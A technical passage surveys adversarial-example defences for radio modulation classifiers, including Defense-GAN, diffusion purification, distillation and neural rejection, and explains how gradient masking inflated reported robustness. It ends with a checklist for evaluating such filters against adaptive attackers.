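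Baishya and Manoj also reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. They created half of the attack examples with PGD and half with the one-step FGSM. With ten-step PGD, 1,000 examples would take 5,500 gradient computations, compared with 10,000 if PGD created them all. They kept the large layer fixed and trained only about 126,000 parameters, aiming to make this training possible on the device itself.

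| Classifier | Clean accuracy before adversarial training | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Distilled | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| Distilled and pruned | 77.1% | 73.4% |

The pruned classifier was much smaller than the standard one but more accurate on clean signals. When all the classifiers were adversarially trained and the perturbation was as strong as the noise, both distilled versions scored about 20 percentage points higher than the standard one under white-box PGD. Most of the gain seems to come from distillation, since pruning lowered clean accuracy slightly.

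### Rejecting signals without a GAN

A small classifier can also reject signals that it doesn't recognise. In the 2024 hybrid defence by Zhang and colleagues, a method called neural rejection takes the features ζ from the classifier's last hidden layer and passes them to a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM compares them with stored training examples ζ_i and gives each class a score:

score(ζ) = Σ α_i · y_i · exp(−γ · ||ζ − ζ_i||²) + b

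Training sets the weights α_i and the constant b, and y_i indicates whether example i belongs to the class. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as the features move away from a stored example, so features unlike any in the training data add little to any class's score. The system chooses the class with the highest score, but rejects the signal if that score is below a threshold.

The SVM needs no search, and the memory and computation it uses depend on how many examples it stores. For instance, 1,000 examples with 256 features each would take about 1 MB and need roughly 256,000 multiplications per signal. That is about a millionth of the computation needed to search one Defense-GAN generator.

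Zhang and colleagues combined the SVM with a form of adversarial training that gives each signal its own perturbation limit. They tested it against an attacker who knew both parts and used PGD to lower the score of the true class and raise the score of a wrong one until the system accepted the wrong answer. When the perturbation had a tenth of the noise power, the combined defence scored about 12 percentage points higher than an earlier version of neural rejection, and 30 points higher than an adversarially trained classifier.

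Those scores count every rejected attack as a success, and the threshold also rejects 10% of clean signals. Reported clean accuracy rose from 74.5% without a defence to 78.7% with it. If the second figure covers only accepted signals, the system correctly classifies about 71% of all clean signals, fewer than the classifier does without a defence.

### When the channel changes

A robust classifier can become inaccurate in a new radio environment, just as a generator can. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, address both problems without a generator. They first train the classifier with meta-learning, which looks for parameters θ that adapt quickly to a new attack:

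θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_support(θ)
θ ← θ − β · ∇L_query(θ′)

The first line adapts the classifier to one attack using some of the examples. The second changes the starting parameters so that the adapted classifier does better on the remaining examples. The numbers α and β set the step sizes.

After deployment, the classifier adapts to the new channel using many unlabelled signals and a few pilot signals, whose modulation is known in advance. A second network is trained to distinguish old signals from new ones by their features, while the classifier is trained to produce features that prevent this. What the classifier learned from the original training data should then carry over to the new channel.

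Owfi and colleagues trained on RML2016.10a and adapted to the harder RadioML2018.01A, using seven modulation types that appear in both. They combined five attack methods with eleven substitute networks and held out five of the 55 pairs for the final test. Each method has eleven pairs and only five pairs were held out, so every method must also have appeared in training. The test covers new pairs and a new channel, but not a new attack method. All the attacks were black-box.

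Classifying a signal takes one forward pass, but adapting to a new channel means training again with the original data. At four bytes per number, the seven modulation types from RML2016.10a take up about 143 MB, slightly more than the eleven generators that the design avoids would need. A small device would have to keep only part of that data or let a server adapt the model.

### Comparing the options

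Where possible, the table compares these designs for a task with eleven classes. The figures for GAN searches are estimates based on Defense-GAN's generator and graphics card, with 200 steps and ten starts unless stated otherwise. The other times come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Design | Memory | Time per input | Needs attack examples? | Testing |
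|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven generators, all searched | 132 MB | 7.4 s | No | Black-box FGSM, with four generators |
| Conditional generator, one search per class | 12 MB | 7.4 s | No | Black-box FGSM on images |
| Conditional generator with encoder, one start and 50 steps per class | 16 MB | 1.5 s | No | This combination is untested |
| Eleven generators, top three searched for flagged inputs | 133 MB | 0.06 s on average, 2 s if flagged | Yes, for the detector | This combination is untested |
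| Label check on a server, Li and colleagues | One generator on the server | 0.062 s, including classification | No | Small test, attacker unaware of the check |
| Diffusion with a GAN, Khalili and colleagues | Fits on a Jetson Orin Nano | Probably tens of milliseconds | No | White-box attacks on images |
| One-step diffusion, Lei and colleagues | Probably over 1 GB | 0.1 s | Yes | Attacks on ImageNet photographs |
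| Distilled transformer, Zhang and colleagues | 0.9 MB | One classifier pass | Yes | White-box PGD |
| Distilled and pruned classifier, Baishya and Manoj | About 1.3 MB | One classifier pass | Yes | Five attacks, including white-box PGD |
| Neural rejection, Zhang and colleagues | About 12 MB | One classifier pass and the SVM | Yes | White-box PGD adapted to the defence |
| Meta-learning and adaptation, Owfi and colleagues | Classifier, plus up to 143 MB of data for adapting | One classifier pass, plus occasional retraining | Yes | Black-box attacks on a new channel |

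## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows about it

A filter can do well in a white-box test without making the classifier safer, because the attack may have failed for technical reasons. When researchers retested such filters with better attacks, accuracy usually fell sharply, in one case from 96% to 3%.

### How a filter hides gradients

If a filter makes the gradient of the classifier's loss zero, random or wrong, a gradient attack has no useful direction to follow and produces a harmless perturbation. Researchers call this gradient masking. Harmful perturbations still exist, and a different attack may find them.

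Suppose the toy classifier from the first section, with weights (1, −2, 3, −1), sits behind a filter that rounds every number to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient through the filter is zero and FGSM does nothing. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. With ε = 0.06, the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) becomes (0.54, 0.26, 0.04, 0.36), which the filter rounds to (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.4). The total falls from 0.2 to −0.5, while without the filter it would have fallen only to −0.22. The rounding does undo changes smaller than 0.05, so the filter gives some protection, but much less than the FGSM result suggests.

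Defense-GAN hides gradients less obviously. Its search starts from random points, so the gradient varies from run to run. Each search also takes hundreds of steps, and a gradient traced back through them can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, where Defense-GAN appeared. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partly. They used three techniques, which assume different things:

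- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real filter but computes the gradient as if a simpler function had taken its place, often one that returns the input unchanged. It assumes that the two behave similarly.
- Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random runs. It assumes that the attacker can run the filter many times.
- Reparameterisation looks for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. It assumes that the attacker has the generator.

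They also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't make attacks more successful.

Samangouei and colleagues' results for Defense-GAN show at least the second and third signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although a defence with none of the five signs may still be masking gradients.

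### Defense-GAN, from 96% to 3%

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST in two ways. They first assumed a perfect search, which always returns the generator output nearest to the input. Such a filter leaves any generator output unchanged, so they looked for outputs close to a real digit that the classifier nevertheless mislabelled. They found one for every digit they tried. The average L2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no filter, so even a perfect search would make the attacker's task only slightly harder.

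These examples did not defeat the real filter, because its search often returned a different image. The second attack used BPDA and treated the search as if it returned its input unchanged. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with the perturbation limited to 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4.0 for the whole image.

Jalal and colleagues cut accuracy much further under the same limit. Their attacker has the generator and the classifier, and looks among the images the generator can produce for one that the classifier still mislabels after small random changes. If the filter's search then returns a slightly different image, the classifier will probably mislabel that one too. Accuracy fell to 5% when the filter used the 200 steps and 10 restarts that Samangouei and colleagues had used, and to 3% with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts, so making each search a hundred times as long gave no protection.

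An L2 limit of 4.0 is large for MNIST, where an average change of 1.45 is enough to fool an unprotected classifier. But the limit is fair to Defense-GAN, because Samangouei and colleagues tested it against FGSM with ε = 0.3, which can produce a change of up to 8.4. The 3% figure therefore refutes their white-box results, but it doesn't show how well the filter works against much smaller changes.

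### Search failures and wrong answers

More restarts or better starting points can help when the search gets stuck. But the search may also work perfectly and still return an output that the classifier mislabels, and a better search would only return that output more reliably.

In the tests on Defense-GAN, search failures partly hid the classifier's wrong answers. Improving the search would raise accuracy on clean images, but it might also allow the attack that assumes a perfect search to succeed.

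Some outputs, such as shapes between a 3 and a 5, have no correct label, so retraining can't teach the classifier to label them correctly. Chen and colleagues tried to keep the search away from such outputs by penalising latent vectors that looked unlike random draws from the GAN's usual distribution, but the generator still produced images unlike real digits.

An evaluator can measure the two problems separately. They can run the generator's outputs through the filter and count how often the search returns a different image. They can also test the classifier without running the filter, by looking among the generator's outputs for images that are close to real ones but that the classifier mislabels.

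Jalal and colleagues derive a condition that would rule out both problems. Suppose every clean input lies within a distance η of the output that the search returns for it, the filter rejects any input further than η from its match, and the attacker can move the input by at most ε. The outputs for the clean and altered versions are then at most

η + ε + η = 2η + ε

apart. If the classifier gives the same label to every pair of generator outputs that close together, no attack within the limit can change its answer, however badly the search performs.

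The condition is very hard to meet with a real generator. A typical squared error of 0.013 per pixel on MNIST corresponds to a distance of about 3.2 for the whole image. With ε = 1.5, the classifier would have to give the same label to outputs up to 7.9 apart, which is probably more than the distance between some 4s and 9s. Most of the 7.9 comes from the generator's own error.

### What the defenders did next

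Jalal and colleagues adapted their attack for adversarial training. They search for pairs of similar generator outputs that the classifier classifies differently, then train it to classify them alike. They alternate this with ordinary adversarial training on real images. This method targets the classifier's errors directly, and the final classifier runs without a filter, so the generator adds no computation per input.

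| Training method | PGD, L2 limit 1.5 | PGD, L2 limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES, a later form of adversarial training | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| With generator pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The 95.2% is remarkable for a classifier trained with a limit of 1.5. It could be real robustness, but a larger limit hardly helps the attacker, which is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 made almost no difference, so the attack wasn't failing for lack of steps, but masked gradients could still explain the result. The results would be more convincing if they included an attack that doesn't use gradients.

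For a classifier that labels faces by gender, training reduced the share of generated pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%, so many wrong answers remained. The method also needs careful tuning, because too many generated pairs can make the classifier learn quirks of the generator and do no better than guessing on real digits.

Chen and colleagues report that Defense-GAN and analysis by synthesis, which uses one VAE per class, both still gave protection comparable to adversarial training under their attack. They used only 100 images and two classes at a time, so the result may not hold for all ten digits.

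### A weak attack can favour the wrong design

A poor attack can also mislead a builder about which settings are better. Chen and colleagues compared BPDA with their own attack, which traces the gradient through only the last few steps of the search. These are the average L2 changes that each attack needed against Defense-GAN, with pixel values from −1 to 1:

| Length of latent vector | BPDA | Chen and colleagues' attack |
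|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

Shortening the latent vector from 32 to 8 makes the filter 63% harder to attack when measured with BPDA, but only 3% harder when measured with the better attack. BPDA overstates the gain because it assumes that the altered image lies close to the generator's range, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the latent vector gets shorter. For analysis by synthesis, however, a short latent vector still gave a 24% gain under the better attack.

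In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested a wider group of nine defences and found inflated results across it. Like Defense-GAN, these defences optimise or iterate while classifying an input. The table shows five that alter the input, tested on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy under attack without the defence.

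| How the defence alters the input | Running time | Reported | Retested | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises the loss on a second, self-supervised task | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Matches features of related images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise with a model of the data | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowers a discriminator's suspicion score | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
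| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The last defence is a clear case of gradient masking. Making the classifier more confident in its first prediction can't correct that prediction, so the reported gain of almost 13 percentage points came entirely from making the attack less effective. The gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label.

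Four of the nine defences made an already robust classifier weaker, and none significantly improved on a good classifier with no such defence. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising, because a defence that adapts to each input can respond in ways that a fixed network can't.

### Diffusion cleaning under stronger tests

DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it in many steps, has had a similar history. Storing every step takes so much memory that early tests approximated the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead computed it through a shortened version of the process. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed exact gradients by saving each intermediate image and recalculating the rest when needed. This roughly doubles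 the time but keeps memory use constant.

The noise is random, so the same image can get different answers in different runs. If the classifier labels a filtered image correctly in 90% of runs, a single test will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error. Wang, Fu and colleagues point out in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing once understates this risk. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten cleaned copies fooled the classifier. They also tested a safer version of the filter that takes a majority vote.

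The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The classifiers and test images vary slightly.

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients, as originally reported | 70.6% |
| Shortened process, Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| Exact gradients, averaged over 50 runs, Du and colleagues | 42.8% |
| Exact gradients, majority of ten, Kassis and colleagues | 39.5% |
| Exact gradients, any error in ten counts, Kassis and colleagues | 17.2% |

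*ADBM* (2024) also tested DiffPure with full gradients and found 41% to 46%, depending on the settings. Several groups therefore agree that a realistic figure is about 40% to 47%, far below the original, when one unlucky run doesn't count as a failure.

The choice of attack matters as much as the gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86% accuracy under BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to BPDA's usual assumption that a defense leaves a clean image almost unchanged, which holds for JPEG and blurring but not for diffusion, which changes the image substantially. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 64% under AutoAttack and 47% under PGD averaged over random runs.

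A BPDA test can overestimate robustness even more when the filter takes many steps. Du and colleagues tested a filter that moves each input in 1,500 small random steps towards images that a trained network scores as likely. Accuracy under attack was 54.9% in the original BPDA test and 6.1% when the attack used exact gradients.

Kassis and colleagues found an extreme case in MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software doesn't trace gradients through that guidance by default, so the original attack had almost no gradient to follow. Restoring the missing gradients lowered accuracy from the reported 92.7% to 25.8% by majority vote, and to 2.7% when any error counted.

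They also prove that an attack with accurate gradients affects the diffusion network as well as the classifier, steering the network towards images of the wrong class. This is analogous to a classifier mislabelling a GAN generator's own output. Their strongest attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise doesn't hide. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack constrains a measure of visual similarity rather than the largest pixel change, so it doesn't contradict results for ε = 8/255.

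Defenders have responded, but their evidence is limited so far. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth attack reduces two standard diffusion cleaners to 0% and reports that its own method holds up much better in a test on 64 images. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and reports 69.1% against an attacker who knows everything about the filter. But that attacker used BPDA, so the figure may be far too high.

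### What changes with one generator per class

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published adaptive test of the radio mixture GAN. The most similar defense that has been tested is analysis by synthesis, but its results on handwritten digits can't replace a test on radio signals, where some classes are contained in others.

An evaluator has to attack everything that affects the answer: all the generators, the search with the same number of steps and restarts as in actual use, the rule for comparing distances, and the classifier. If the system also uses a detector or searches only the three most likely types, the test must include that as well. Keeping the generators secret would help only a little, because modulation schemes are public. An attacker could simulate signals, train similar generators, and hope that attacks on them transfer to the real system.

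Choosing the generator with the smallest distance masks gradients. A slightly altered 8PSK frame usually gets the same generator, so the classifier still labels it 8PSK. The gradient of the classifier's loss can be almost zero even when the QPSK generator is nearly as close. An attack on the classifier's output would then make the filter look highly robust until the choice of generator changes.

The quantity to test is the gap between the distances. If i is the right type and d_j(x) is the distance from the input to generator j's closest output, then

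gap(x) = min over j ≠ i of d_j(x) − d_i(x)

The filter picks a wrong generator when the gap falls below zero. In the earlier example, the 8PSK and QPSK distances were 20 and 21, so the gap was 1. Before running any attack, evaluators can measure the gap on clean frames to see which pairs of types are most at risk.

The closest wrong generator may change during the attack, and an attack that always targets the current closest one can get stuck between two. The evaluator should therefore run a separate attack for each wrong type, which means three attacks per frame with four types and 23 with 24 types.

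A longer search helps the 8PSK generator match its own frames, which reduces search failures, but it may also help the generator match QPSK frames, which would lead to wrong answers. Testing with both the normal search and a much longer one would show which effect is larger.

An attack with 100 steps, each averaged over 20 random runs, runs the filter 2,000 times per frame. Searching four generators together on the Defense-GAN graphics card takes an estimated 1.1 seconds per run, so the attack would take 37 minutes per frame and 25 days for 1,000 frames. Trying all three wrong types would take about 76 days. Newer hardware would be faster. The long running time doesn't protect the filter, because a real attacker may need only one frame to work. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust.

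### A checklist, in order

The cheapest tests come first, so a builder can stop early if the filter fails one.

1. Measure clean accuracy with the filter on, separately for each class, and compare it with the classifier alone.

2. Run several types of attack at several strengths, and increase the strength until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is probably broken. When reusing attacks made for the unprotected classifier, include the perturbations that failed there. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack returns the unaltered input in those cases, so some published tests had consisted mostly of clean images.

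3. Repeat every test with new random starts. When Du and colleagues ran DiffPure once on each of the same 60 images, three trials gave 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 runs per image, the range narrowed to between 55% and 58%. Report the average as well as the share of inputs that the system gets right in every run.

4. Attack the whole pipeline. Use exact gradients where possible, then approximate ones, a search within each generator's range, and an attack that needs only the final label. For per-class filters, attack the gap between distances too.

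5. Compare the filter with alternatives that cost the same to run. For four per-class generators, these include one generator with four times as many restarts and a larger, adversarially trained classifier. Cheap filters such as JPEG belong in the comparison as well, but they must face equally strong attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two on images of web pages that an AI agent had to read. An attack designed for the filter cut accuracy from 40% to 8% with JPEG, and from 40% to 12% with added random noise.

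6. For radio, repeat the tests over the full range of noise levels that the receiver will meet, and on channels that were not in the training data. State the perturbation's power relative to the noise, and test random noise of the same power as a control. If random noise does as much harm as the attack, the filter's problem is ordinary reception, and it will make mistakes with no attacker present.
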